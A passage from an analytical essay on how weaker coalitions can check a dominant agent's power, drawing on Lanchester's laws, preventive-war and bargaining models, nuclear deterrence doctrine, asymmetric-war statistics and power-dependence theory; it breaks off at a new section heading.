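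Human coalitions also have to agree before they act. They may need a vote, as the EU does before it can use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, while a single agent can choose a target and a time by itself. Even after they agree, allies with different ammunition, radios and languages cannot easily resupply one another or direct one another's fire.

Members may also keep secrets from each other. In several models of the balance of power, an ally may later attack, so a state has reason to hide its best weapons and intelligence sources even from its partners. Members then spend resources separately learning the same things, and none can build on everything the others know.

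### Why it may be stronger than the sum

Under the square law, any two groups that join forces are stronger than the sum of their separate strengths. MacKay shows that a mixed force's strength equals its total numbers squared times the average effectiveness of its units. Five units with an effectiveness of 4 have a strength of 100, and five with an effectiveness of 1 have a strength of 25. Together they have a strength of 250, because the weaker five draw fire that would otherwise hit the stronger five. This works only if the opponent cannot pick out the stronger units and destroy them first.

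Members with different skills can add still more. MacKay considers a force in which some units support the others, and assumes that the fighters' effectiveness rises in proportion to the number of supporters per fighter. Under that assumption, the force is strongest when half its units are in support. A coalition member that fights poorly may therefore still contribute a lot through supply, repair or scouting.

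The strongest agent can itself be defeated in detail, one part of its forces at a time, if it has to defend several fronts. Suppose an agent with 70 units guards two borders with 35 each, and a coalition with 60 attacks first one and then the other. Under the square law, the coalition beats both halves and has about 34 units left, even though the agent started with more than half of all the resources. This works only if the coalition can concentrate its forces and the agent cannot. If both sides split in half and fight two identical battles at once, the result is the same as in a single battle. An agent positioned between its enemies may also be able to move troops between borders faster than the allies can join up.

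Separate attempts can also beat a joint one when a single success is enough, for example when one breach would bring down a defence. If *m* is 1, a member with 10 units has a 12.5% chance against an agent with 70. Six independent attempts give a 55% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 46% if the six fight together. If *m* is 5, each attempt has only about a 1 in 17,000 chance, so repeated attempts are of no practical use.

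### When numbers can replace quality

The strength of weak units adds up only if each can do the opponent some harm. No number of riflemen can sink a submerged submarine, for example. In Lanchester's equations, a force's strength is *bn*², where *b* is the effectiveness of each unit and *n* is the number of units, so if *b* is zero, the strength is zero however large *n* becomes.

The weak units must also be able to reach the opponent together. *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* tested this with simulated battles in a game and with real ants. Small armies of strong fighters did better against large armies of weak ones when the battlefield was complex. Lymbery, one of the researchers, explained in CSIRO's *Ant wars* that large armies win by surrounding their enemies and concentrating their attacks, which is harder in tunnels, alleyways or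 difficult terrain.

Finally, a larger crowd must not be easier for the opponent to hit. The square law assumes that the opponent destroys targets at a fixed rate, however many there are. Artillery fired blindly into an area hits more soldiers when the area holds more of them, and MacKay shows that the linear law then applies. He argues that something similar can happen with aimed fire when a small, technologically superior force faces a very large one. The small force finds targets everywhere, while most of its enemies cannot join the fight, so it may win at least the early stages of a battle it would lose under the square law.

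The laws' predictions differ more as the gap in quality grows. If an opponent goes from 100 to 400 times as effective as a weak unit, the number of weak units needed to match it rises from 10 to 20 under the square law, but from 100 to 400 under the linear law.

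## When the strongest agent is growing faster than the rest

Contest formulas and Lanchester's laws give the odds based on strengths measured at one moment. If the strongest agent grows faster than its neighbours, a coalition that could beat it today may lose to it later. The coalition's members have to decide what to do while they still have the advantage.

### How much time the coalition has

Suppose the strongest agent holds a share *s* of all resources, less than half, and grows at a rate *g* per period, while the others grow at a slower rate *h*. After *t* periods, the agent has *s*(1 + *g*)ᵗ and the others have (1 − *s*)(1 + *h*)ᵗ, measured as fractions of the original total. The agent reaches half when the two amounts are equal, which happens after

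*t* = ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*))

periods. Take the agent with 40 units and its six neighbours with 10 each, and let the agent grow by 50% a period and the neighbours by 20%. Then *t* is ln 1.5 / ln 1.25, or about 1.8 periods. After one period the agent has 60 units against 72 for all the neighbours together, and after two it has 90 against 86.4.

The coalition comes to need all six neighbours even sooner. At the start, any five of them can beat the agent. After one period, five together have exactly 60 units and can only tie, so the agent is safe if even one neighbour doesn't take part.

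A smaller difference in growth leaves much more time. If the agent grows at 5% a year and the others at 2%, as national economies might, the agent takes 14 years to go from 40% to half of all resources. If the neighbours in the first example raised their growth from 20% to 35%, the agent would need nearly four periods to reach half instead of 1.8. Destroying a quarter of the agent's resources would delay it less, even if the coalition lost nothing in the attack. The agent would then have 30 units against 60 and would pass half after 3.1 periods, unless the attack also slowed its growth.

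### Preventive war and its alternatives

A state fights a preventive war because it expects to be in a worse position to fight later. The political scientist Jack Levy distinguishes this from preemption, in which a state strikes first because it feels it has no choice. His example of prevention is Germany in 1914. On a reading that historians still dispute, German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rising power but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

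Niou and Ordeshook added growth to their balance-of-power theory in 1987 with a two-period model. Each state divides its resources between defence, which protects it now, and investment, which makes it larger in the second period. Coalitions can fight preventive wars in the first period against a state that would otherwise become too strong in the second. Niou and Ordeshook found that states can respond to uneven growth in several ways, only some of which involve war.

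Investing in growth can leave an agent exposed because it has less left for defence. If the agent with 40 units puts 15 into growth, it has only 25 for defence, and three neighbours with 10 each can beat it. It may therefore have to grow more slowly to stay safe, which gives the others more time. But the neighbours also have to choose between growth and defence, and if they put everything into defence they fall further behind.

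Declining states have often chosen alternatives to war. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* finds that leaders of declining authoritarian states have preferred to attack, while declining democracies have accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength. President Eisenhower considered attacking the Soviet Union, but the United States kept paying for deterrence instead. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, quoted in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), he worried that the cost of indefinite deterrence might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship, and that Americans might then have to ask whether they had a duty to start the war at the best moment.

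### Why a promise of restraint may not be enough

A rising agent and a coalition can fail to reach a settlement that both prefer to war, even though war destroys things they could have shared. The coalition could agree not to attack now in exchange for the agent's promise not to exploit its strength later, but *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides know this promise would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. Even a sincere government cannot guarantee what its successors will do unless it finds a way to bind them.

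Powell works out how large a shift in power has to be before this problem leads to war. Suppose the two sides are disputing something worth 100, and war would destroy 20 of it. The coalition has a 60% chance of winning now, so it can expect 48 from a war and the agent can expect 32. Both would do better by dividing the 100 equally. But if the agent's chance of winning is going to rise from 40% to 70%, it can expect 56 from a later war and will not settle for less. That leaves the coalition with at most 44, so it prefers to fight now. If the agent's chance were to rise only to 60%, the coalition could satisfy it with 48 and keep 52, so the coalition would do better to wait.

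More generally, let *d* be the fraction of the prize that war destroys and Δ the coming increase in the agent's chance of winning. A coalition that cares enough about the future will fight now if

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

If war destroys 20%, the agent's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points to justify a war. Whether growth raises it that much depends on how strongly relative strength affects who wins, which the exponent *m* in the contest success function measures. Suppose the agent grows from 40 units to 90 over two periods while its neighbours grow from 60 to 86.4, and both grow at the same rate after that. With an *m* of 1, the agent's chance of winning rises from 40% to 51%, which is too little. With an *m* of 5, it rises from 12% to 55%, which is enough. In the original Niou–Ordeshook model, the larger side always wins, so the agent's chance jumps from 0% to 100%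 when it passes half of the total.

Powell's condition concerns the shift in power from one period to the next. Krainin (2017) shows that slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, possibly after a delay. So a coalition that sees no reason to fight this year may find one later if the agent keeps growing.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this kind of explanation does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. In Powell's simplest case, fighting solves it by eliminating the loser. A real coalition may win a few battles and then negotiate with an agent that is still growing. Unless the settlement changes the agent's growth or its means of attack, the coalition will face the same problem again, as it would after destroying a quarter of the agent's resources.

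### Taking a little at a time

The agent can also grow by extracting concessions. Land ceded today may provide it with soldiers, money or a better position for its next demand. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled this with two states, A and B. In each period A announces a new division of the territory, and B either accepts it or goes to war. The odds in that war depend on how much territory each state held in the previous period, and the loser is eliminated.

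Fearon proves that if the territory can be divided finely and the odds change smoothly, B does not fight at once, even though every concession makes the next demand harder to resist. A can always find a demand small enough that B would rather accept it than fight. Because B cares about its future strength, A has to take less at a time than it otherwise could, but A can still keep making new demands.

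Where the process ends depends on how sharply territory affects the odds. In Fearon's simplest version, when A holds a share *x* of the territory, its chance of winning is

½(1 − *b*) + *bx*

within the limits of 0 and 1. The number *b* measures how sharply the odds respond. Suppose a war would cost B half of what the whole territory yields in one period, and both states value the next period's income at 90% of this period's.

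If *b* is ½, the stable division gives A 60% of the territory. If A started with 80%, for example, it would have only a 65% chance of winning a war, so B could credibly threaten to fight, and A would have to hand back land until it held about 60%. B's threat works here because losing land reduces its military power less than proportionately.

If *b* is 2, the odds respond sharply. If A starts with 60%, it takes less than 1% of the territory in the first period and gradually more in each period after that. By the fifteenth period, B has given up everything without a fight. The starting point now decides the outcome, because A would shrink almost to nothing if it started with less than 45%.

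The agent may never commit a violation large enough for a coalition to find worth punishing. It can take resources in small slices, each a smaller loss to the victim than a war would be, until it holds more than half of the total. Fearon warns that coalitions may change this result when there are more than two states. In the Niou–Ordeshook model, other states would refuse to let the agent take the slice that made it predominant, but they wouldn't have that reason to resist the earlier ones. To recognize that slice, they would also need to know exactly how close the agent was to half.

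War breaks out in Fearon's model if a small concession causes a sudden jump in the recipient's military power, as giving up a mountain pass or a river bank might. He finds that even a small jump can be enough if states care strongly about the future. Powell later showed that this depends on how the model represents the losses from war. If war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to ensure a war. When war destroys 20% of the benefits, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points, and few mountain passes or river banks would shift power that much.

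British policy before the Second World War shows how hard it is to judge a series of demands while it is under way. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the head of the Foreign Office, Alexander Cadogan, accepted that taking Austria and the German-speaking Sudetenland might be only a first step eastward, but thought it need not be. Czechoslovakia lost the Sudetenland that autumn, and Powell cites this as a case where the concession was itself a source of military power. By late August 1939, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could see no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east. By the time Britain understood Germany's aims better and went to war, concessions had already made Germany stronger.

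### When power and benefits diverge

Political scientists have long argued about whether an equal balance of power or the dominance of one state is more peaceful. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, concludes that neither is safer in itself, because the risk of war in his model depends on whether each state's share of the benefits matches what it could expect to win by force.

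Two states bargain over territory, and neither knows how costly the other would find a war. Each believes that any cost between nothing and the full value of the territory is equally likely. Let *z* be the gap between a state's share of the territory and its chance of winning a war. The probability of war is *z* − *z*² when *z* is below one half and one quarter when it is larger. A state with 40% of the territory and a 40% chance of winning has nothing to gain by fighting, and the probability of war is zero. If its chance of winning rises to 60% but its territory stays the same, the probability of war rises to 16%. The other state would offer some land to avoid a war, but it does not know how much is needed, so it may risk offering too little.

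A growing agent is a particular problem for a norm against taking territory, because the norm fixes the division of land while the agent's power increases. The better the others enforce the norm, the wider the gap between the agent's power and its share of the land. Conceding land would narrow the gap but might start the slide that Fearon describes, in which each concession makes the agent stronger and able to demand more. A coalition might do better to offer benefits that do not add to the agent's strength. In Fearon's model, when the disputed territory has no effect on military power, the demanding state makes one larger gain and then stops.

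Powell's result comes from a model with only two states, whose power does not change while they bargain. Tests on real wars have produced mixed results, with some finding equality safer, some finding dominance safer, and others finding no relationship. Powell suggests that this may be partly because few of the tests accounted for how benefits were already divided.

### Acting on a forecast

A coalition that fights early relies on a prediction about growth, and small errors in that prediction can greatly change when, or whether, the strongest agent reaches half of all resources. An agent that starts with 40% and grows at 50% a period, while the others grow at 20%, reaches half in 1.8 periods. If it grows at 30%, it needs about five periods, and if it grows at 20%, it never reaches half.

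In the dispute over a prize of 100, the coalition could expect 48 from fighting now. Waiting would give it 44 if the agent's chance of winning rose to 70%, but 68 if the agent did not grow, because the coalition could then satisfy it with 32. Fighting now is therefore better only if the coalition is more than 83% sure that the agent will grow. States should rarely be that certain. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic shifts large and rapid enough to produce preventive war are exceedingly rare.

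It is also hard to establish how often such fears have caused wars, because leaders act on the growth they expect, which may differ from the growth recorded in historical data. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* makes this point about earlier statistical tests. If a preventive war stops a rival's growth, nobody can check afterward whether the forecast was right.

Prevention may also break the norm the coalition wants to protect. A rule against attacking others does not forbid growth, so attacking an agent that has only grown violates the rule. *Putin's Preventive War* (2025) examines Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a preventive war, but allows that nationalist or imperialist ideology may explain it better. If the preventive reading is even partly right, fear of a future shift in power contributed to a serious breach of the rule against conquest. Proposals to sabotage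 a rival's AI project before it gets too far ahead face the same problem.

A policy of prevention also weakens deterrence, because an agent that expects to be attacked merely for growing has less to lose by breaking the rules first. A coalition can reduce this problem by announcing a limit, as arms control treaties do, and punishing only growth beyond it. The agent can then avoid punishment by staying within the limit. But the coalition must be able to see when the agent crosses the limit, and must set it low enough that the coalition can still win at that point.

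## Threatening damage the strong will not accept

A coalition that misjudges the agent's growth, or takes too long to agree, may no longer be able to win a war. It may still be able to prevent one by threatening unacceptable damage, which is damage greater than anything the stronger side could gain by attacking, even if it won. The six neighbours could do this when the damage they threatened to do to the agent with 70 units outweighed the value of the territory it wanted.

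The attacker is again deterred if *r* × *D* > *G*, where *G* is now the value of the prize, *D* is the damage the victim could do, and *r* is the probability the attacker assigns to the victim doing it. This condition does not include either side's chance of winning, so a state that relies on what Schelling called the power to hurt does not need to match its opponent's army.

### Deterrence of the strong by the weak

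France built its national defence on this idea. Air force general Pierre Gallois developed the theory of *dissuasion du faible au fort*, or deterrence of the strong by the weak, and President Charles de Gaulle made it policy. According to *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine* (Fried, 2026), de Gaulle set out the plan in November 1959, before France had tested a nuclear weapon. He argued that the American promise to defend France had become harder to believe because the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in nuclear arms, and that France therefore needed a force that it alone controlled.

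France's nuclear force could not destroy the far larger Soviet arsenal, so France threatened Soviet cities and economic centres instead. De Gaulle said in 1963 that "deterrence is proportional to the stake", meaning that the damage only had to outweigh what an aggressor would gain by attacking France. He is also said to have doubted that anyone would lightly attack people able to kill 80 million Russians, even if the Russians could kill 800 million French, supposing there were that many.

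If the reasoning is right, the weaker state does not have to keep up in an arms race. When its opponent doubles its arsenal, the weaker state can leave its own unchanged, unless the opponent's new weapons make the weaker state's less likely to survive an attack or reach their targets. French doctrine calls this strict sufficiency.

However, the stake depends on what the attacker believes it will gain or lose. A government might want to conquer France for its territory and industry, but it might also want to remove a rival or intimidate other countries, which would make victory worth more to it than France itself. A government that believed its own survival depended on the attack might accept almost any damage.

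### How much damage is enough

American planners set a much higher standard. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, wanted a force that could absorb a Soviet first strike and still achieve what he called assured destruction. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), he first took this to mean destroying 25–30% of the Soviet population and two thirds of Soviet industry, and later lowered the figures to 20–25% and one half. In a statement quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy, McNamara put a quarter of the population at 55 million people.

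Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* describes these numbers as arbitrary assumptions that McNamara's staff made to settle how much nuclear force was necessary. They were never an estimate of what Soviet leaders would give up for a prize. The US Air Force asked for between 2,400 and 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and McNamara bought 1,000. A fixed standard, even a very high one, helped him refuse the rest.

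Britain set a lower threshold for unacceptable damage. Scottish CND's *Unacceptable Damage* (2012), a study by a disarmament campaign, reports that in 1962 the government's Joint Intelligence Committee set two criteria, the destruction of five Soviet cities or of 20, including Moscow in either case. Military analysts had calculated that it would take several hundred weapons to make the Soviet Union break down completely, but the Ministry of Defence never sought that many. In the 1960s and 1970s the main benchmark became the "Moscow criterion", which RUSI's *Britain's Deterrent and the 'Moscow Criterion'* defines as the ability to strike Moscow with relative certainty.

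The five-city criterion rested partly on the unusual idea that Britain could aim to weaken the Soviet Union relative to the United States. Losses matter more to an attacker that has other enemies. If one of the six neighbours could destroy 25 of the agent's 70 units before falling, the agent would have 45 left and the other five neighbours would have 50. The agent would then have lost its majority, as long as it gained nothing usable from the ruins.

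The Soviet Union attacked none of these countries. That outcome is consistent with each of the French, British and American standards, and also with Soviet leaders never having wanted to attack, so it cannot show how much threatened damage was needed to deter them.

### The arithmetic of a surviving force

A weak state has to assume that the strong one will strike first, at its weapons. Suppose it has 100 warheads. Each has a 10% chance of surviving the strike and, if it survives, an 80% chance of getting through the attacker's defences. Each warhead therefore has an 8% chance of arriving, and eight arrive on average. If the fate of each is independent of the others, the chance that none arrives is

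0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00024

or about 1 in 4,200. Allowing one warhead per city, this force has a 91% chance of meeting the lower British criterion of five cities, but only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of meeting the higher one of 20.

The calculation no longer holds when the warheads share a weakness. If all 100 are in one hiding place, which the attacker has a 90% chance of finding, then one time in ten they all survive and about 80 arrive. The average is still eight, but the chance that none arrives rises from 1 in 4,200 to 9 in 10.

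Even a small weakness shared by all the weapons greatly raises the chance of no retaliation. If there is a 5% chance that the attacker can stop the order to fire from going out, the chance of no retaliation is at least 5%, about 200 times what it was. Another thousand warheads would not bring it below 5%. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* made this point about American plans for the 1960s, arguing that even large numbers of hardened missiles do not guarantee retaliation unless they can penetrate the enemy's defences and someone responsible survives to decide on their use.

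As the Council on Geostrategy's *Rebuilding the ladder* notes, Britain's deterrent consists of a single missile submarine on patrol, so all its warheads at sea would survive or be lost together. If that submarine has a 90% chance of staying hidden, Britain has a 10% chance of losing them all. With two submarines that each had only a 70% chance of staying hidden, the chance of losing both would be slightly lower, at 9%, provided that finding one did not help the attacker find the other. France has both submarines and aircraft, and an attacker would have to find each by different means, though both need an order from the president.

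Missile defences also weaken small forces the most. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Not Always Get Through* (2025) calculates that between 48 and 96 warheads from Britain's Polaris submarines could have reached Moscow in the force's early years, when the Soviet Union was ringing the city with nuclear-tipped interceptors. Fifty perfect interceptors would stop an attack by 48 warheads but let through 46 of 96. The Americans planned to overwhelm the defences with numbers, but Britain had too few warheads for that and had to improve the missile instead. In 1972 the Ministry of Defence, worried that Polaris would become ineffective, commissioned a study that again measured damage by its effect on Soviet power relative to American power. The definition of unacceptable damage seems to have depended partly on how much damage Britain could inflict.

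### Whether the victim would retaliate

The argument so far assumes that the victim always fires its surviving warheads. But a government that has lost most of its arsenal may still have its cities, and if it destroys eight of the attacker's cities, it can expect to lose all of its own. A careful attacker would therefore strike only at weapons and offer to spare the cities. Retaliation would then be only revenge, and the victim would lose everything it had left.

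The attacker cannot be sure that the victim will reason this way, and even a small chance of retaliation can deter it. If eight warheads would do 400 units of damage and the prize is worth 10, a 2.5% chance of retaliation is enough to cancel the gain. Anger, a standing order or a misunderstanding could easily create a chance that large. The weak side's threat is most convincing when the attacker means to destroy or occupy it, because the victim then has nothing left to lose by retaliating.

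Such a threat is much less convincing against small demands. No government is likely to invite its own destruction over one border district, and an aggressor that takes territory in slices, as in Fearon's model, may never demand enough at once to make that risk seem worthwhile. The Adam Smith Institute's *British Grand Strategy and Hedging in Europe* argues that Russian leaders might well discount British nuclear threats over anything short of a large-scale attack on the British mainland.

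French doctrine addresses this in two ways. First, France refuses to say exactly where its vital interests begin, so that an aggressor cannot safely stop just short of them. Second, the president may order a single nuclear strike as a warning, which France would not repeat, to show that the conflict has changed in nature. Both raise *r* for middling attacks. But a warning strike invites a nuclear reply, so an aggressor may also doubt that France would launch one.

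### Better sensors and missile defences

The 10% survival rate in the calculation is an assumption, and technology may be lowering it. If it falls to 1%, fewer than one of the 100 warheads arrives on average, and the chance that none arrives rises to 45%. If the attacker's defences also improve, so that only 40% of the surviving warheads get through, that chance rises to 67%. A defence that would let 40 warheads through if the whole arsenal were launched may often stop the one or two that survive a first strike.

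In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber presents the argument he made with Daryl Press in 2017 that this is already happening. States have protected their arsenals by hardening them, for instance in concrete silos, and by hiding them. More accurate weapons undermine hardening, and better remote sensing undermines hiding. In an exchange published as *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for this judgement about American missile submarines. That is a serious gap, since submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to find. But the American fleet is much larger than a weak state could afford, so its safety is little evidence that a country with one submarine at sea would be safe.

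More recent work suggests the worry extends beyond small arsenals. Street (2025), in *Stepping Back from the Brink*, says advanced American conventional weapons threaten the survivability of Russia's and China's nuclear forces. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced the first increase in France's warhead stockpile since 1992, which Fried reads as a possible retreat from strict sufficiency. More warheads can offset a lower survival rate, but France would need ten times as many if 1% survived a strike instead of 10%. Macron was also extending the force's role in Europe, so the increase is weak evidence that French planners fear a disarming strike.

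NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* sets out the optimists' position that even a vulnerable arsenal deters. Their argument has some force, because with a 1% survival rate and the old defences, the attacker still faces a 55% chance of losing at least one city if the victim fires its remaining weapons. Only a very valuable prize would justify that risk. The greater danger may be that better means of disarming a weak state cause the catastrophe its weapons were meant to prevent. Defense Priorities summarises the concern that small nuclear states, fearing the loss of their weapons, have an incentive to use them early and massively.

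### Threats on behalf of others

An agent that can do unacceptable damage protects itself, but to enforce a norm it would have to protect others too. De Gaulle's own argument is a reason to think it would not. He doubted that Americans would risk their cities for France, and a Pole or a Dane could equally doubt that the French would risk theirs for Poland or Denmark.

Macron has tried to narrow this gap. Under the policy he calls forward deterrence, eight European partners, including Germany, Poland and Denmark, can join strategic talks and nuclear exercises, and France may station nuclear-capable aircraft on allied soil. But he has ruled out shared decisions on nuclear use and offers no formal guarantee. Fried calls this a credibility paradox because France insists its weapons can protect Europe but refuses any binding commitment to use them for that purpose.

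A threat of retaliation may deter a large violation even when it is unlikely to be carried out. Suppose, as before, that retaliation would cause damage of 400, and that an aggressor sees a 5% chance that France would retaliate for the conquest of an ally worth 10. The expected damage is 20, which is more than the ally is worth, so the aggressor does not attack. Now suppose the aggressor wants only a border district worth 1 and puts the chance of retaliation at one in a thousand. The expected damage is 0.4, so it attacks. The threat therefore deters the worst violations of the norm against taking territory but not the smaller ones. A nuclear-armed violator can also use the same threat to deter others from helping the victim, as Russia has tried to do since 2022.

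If deterrence fails, enforcing the norm means making the violator give back what it took. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find that nuclear threats meant to force such a change have succeeded only 30% of the time.

### How often the weaker side has won

States without nuclear weapons can also inflict more damage than conquest is worth. The political scientist Andrew Mack explained how in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975). A weak country fights for survival, but its stronger opponent does not, and the wider the gap in power, the less the war matters to the strong side. As the war drags on, voters or rival elites force the stronger government to give up before it has lost militarily. Mack's main example was the American defeat in Vietnam.

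*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2001) tested this against wars fought between 1800 and 1998. It multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, halved the stronger side's total to allow for its other commitments, and kept the wars in which that total was still at least five times the weaker side's. The weaker side won nearly 30% of them. The gap in population and soldiers could be smaller than the fivefold threshold suggests, since a state with 3.2 times as many of each qualifies, but some gaps were much larger. In Vietnam the ratio was about 53 to 1.

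Weak states have also won more often over time. The French Ministry of Defence's note on *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013), which summarises Arreguín-Toft's later book, reports that the weaker side won 12% of very unequal wars in 1800–49 and 51% in 1950–99. Mack's theory cannot easily explain this rise, since the wars in both periods were very unequal. Strong states are not always half-hearted, either. Britain fought two small Boer republics in the South African War of 1899–1902 because it had convinced itself that the fate of its empire depended on the Cape.

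Arreguín-Toft himself attributes the outcomes to strategy. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's forces, while an indirect one attacks its will to fight. The weak side does the latter through guerrilla warfare, and the strong side through what he calls barbarism, chiefly violence against civilians. The strong side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weak side won 63% of those in which they used opposite approaches, and these wars lasted nearly twice as long.

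The second percentage rests on only about 22 wars with opposite approaches, a figure implied by his breakdown by period. Most of the weak side's victories, roughly 36 out of 50, therefore came in wars where strategy should have favoured the strong. The coding also favours the theory. He counted a bombing campaign as barbarism if the attacker continued after damage reports had cast considerable doubt on whether it worked, so failing campaigns were more likely to fall into that category. He also scored stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side. That choice is reasonable for studying deterrence, since a stronger state that foresaw a long stalemate might well decide not to fight.

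A coalition that resists a ruthless opponent by guerrilla war depends on that opponent's restraint, because it leaves farms, towns and families in enemy hands. In the Murid War of 1830–59, Muslim tribes in the Caucasus held off the Russian army from forests and mountain strongholds until the Russians cut down the forests, brought up heavy artillery and destroyed them. Arreguín-Toft expects strong states to win when they answer guerrillas with barbarism.

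### Why strong states' threats fail

A strong state would usually rather get its way by threats than by fighting. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one or more states explicitly demanded that another change the existing situation and threatened force if it refused. The targets complied fully in 41.4% of them. Challengers that spent more on their military than the target succeeded 36.2% of the time, and those that spent less succeeded 59.6% of the time. Threats by nuclear states against non-nuclear ones succeeded 18.2% of the time, compared with 45.8% for all other threats.

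Weakness is unlikely to be an advantage in itself. These comparisons consider only two variables at a time, and strong and weak states make different demands. A weak state may threaten only when it is confident of success, and many targets may give way to a strong state before it has to make a threat. An earlier study by Beardsley and Asal, which Sechser cites, found that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises more often.

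Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010) offers an explanation based on reputation. A target that gives way may look like an easy victim and face more demands later. The challenger could compensate by asking for less or offering something in return, but strong challengers tend to underestimate how much the target cares about its reputation, and so compensate too little.

In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser adds that strength encourages a challenger to gamble. The challenger can make a modest demand that any target would accept, or a larger one that only an irresolute target would accept. If war would inflict losses of 20 on the challenger, 10 on a determined target and 20 on an irresolute one, the challenger makes the larger demand when it puts the chance that the target is determined below 25%. If the challenger grows stronger, so that its own losses fall to 5 and the targets' losses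 rise to 20 and 40, it makes the larger demand when it puts that chance below 44%. If its estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, the chance that the threat fails rises from about 3% to 10%. The stronger challenger still does better on average, because it gains more when the target accepts the larger demand.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that greater power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances of restraint less so. The target then sees less to gain by complying, as in the earlier case where innocent agents were punished nearly as often as violators.

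A state that defies a threat may still suffer for it, however. In the autumn of 1939 Joseph Stalin demanded a naval base, islands and border territory from Finland to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, but Finland had to sue for peace after little more than three months and gave up more land than Stalin had first asked for. Sechser thinks Stalin might have revised his demands if he had foreseen these losses. His *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* (2022) compares this war with the invasion of Ukraine, where the defenders also surprised a much larger army. Finland could hurt the Soviet Union, but that could not deter an attacker that expected an easy victory. Nuclear weapons have an advantage as a deterrent because an attacker can predict what one would do to a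 city far better than how hard a small army will fight.

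## Withholding what the strong agent needs

A coalition that can neither win a war nor threaten unacceptable damage may still have something the strong agent wants. If the agent with 70 units buys its fuel from its six neighbours, they can stop selling it. Workers do the same when they strike, and so do soldiers and officials who refuse a ruler's orders. Someone who rejects an unfair offer withholds only consent, but the other side still loses the deal.

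### Power as dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, put the principle in a short formula. The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A)

He defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B depends more on A when B strongly wants the things A controls, and less when B can easily get them elsewhere, taking into account the expense and effort of doing so. An employee who could take another job nearby depends less on their current employer.

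In this theory, an agent has power only in relation to another agent. Two sides can have power over each other at once, and equal amounts do not cancel out. If the country with the strongest army in the world depends on a small neighbour for one metal, the neighbour has some power over it.

Emerson lists four ways to correct an imbalance. The weaker side can want less of what the stronger side offers, find other sources, make the stronger side value the relationship more, or deny it alternatives. Weaker agents can deny it alternatives by combining. One fuel supplier has little power over a customer who can turn to five others, but if all six refuse to sell, the customer has no other supplier.

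### Why one merchant's boycott fails

Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, worked out when a coalition can restrain someone far stronger than its members. Their example is a medieval ruler whose city depends on foreign merchants for its trade. The ruler could rob any merchant, and the merchants' home towns could seldom send soldiers to stop him because fortifications gave defenders the advantage, so the merchants could respond only by staying away.

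Greif sets out the model again in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. Each period *x* merchants visit the city, and their trade has a total value of *f*(*x*). This value rises with the number of merchants until it peaks at *x*\*, the efficient volume of trade. For each unit of value, the city collects a tax τ and spends *c* on protection and other services, and the merchants bear costs of κ. If the city keeps its promises, it earns

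(τ − *c*) × *f*(*x*)

and each merchant earns (1 − τ − κ) × *f*(*x*)/*x*. If the city withholds protection from a fraction ε of the merchants, it saves part of its costs and earns

(τ − *c*(1 − ε)) × *f*(*x*)

The victims still pay the tax and their own costs but receive nothing for their goods, so each loses (τ + κ) × *f*(*x*)/*x*. The city's saving can also represent goods the ruler confiscates.

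The city's patience determines how much it weighs future losses. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value the city puts on a unit of income next period compared with one now. One unit in every future period is then worth γ = δ/(1 − δ) today. When δ is 0.9, γ is 9.

Suppose that *f*(*x*) = 2*x* − *x*²/1000, which peaks at 1,000 merchants with trade worth 1,000. The city taxes 15% of the value of trade and spends 10% on services, and δ is 0.9. An honest city earns 50 per period. By cheating one merchant it saves 0.1. If he never comes back, the value of trade falls from 1,000 to 999.999 per period, which costs the city 0.00045 in present value. The city therefore gains over 200 times as much from cheating him as it loses from his absence.

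A cheated merchant's business is worth little to the city when trade is at its efficient volume, because one merchant more or less makes almost no difference. Greif and colleagues prove that, at this volume, a boycott by the victims alone cannot stop the city from cheating, whatever the tax and however patient the ruler. This remains true even if word of mouth spreads news of the cheating, as long as each case reaches only a limited number of other merchants.

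But the proof treats each merchant as infinitely small. In the example, the city would still cheat one merchant if ten left as a result, but not if fifteen did. A city visited by fewer, larger merchants might therefore behave well without any formal organisation among them. Around 1050 the ruler of Sicily doubled the tariff on the Maghribis, a group of Jewish traders. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and he removed the extra tariff after a year.

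### The embargo and those who break it

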